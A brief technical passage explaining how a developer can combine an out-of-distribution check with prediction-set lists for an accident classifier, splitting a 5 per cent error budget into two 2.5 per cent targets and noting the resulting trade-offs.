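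A developer can combine the two safeguards by first checking whether the readings resemble the training data and showing a list only if they do. If each step has a 5 per cent error target, a known accident could be rejected or missing from its list up to 10 per cent of the time. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the developer would set each target at 2.5 per cent, which moves both thresholds from the 136th smallest score to the 140th. The crew would then see longer lists, and the classifier would accept more unknown accidents as known.
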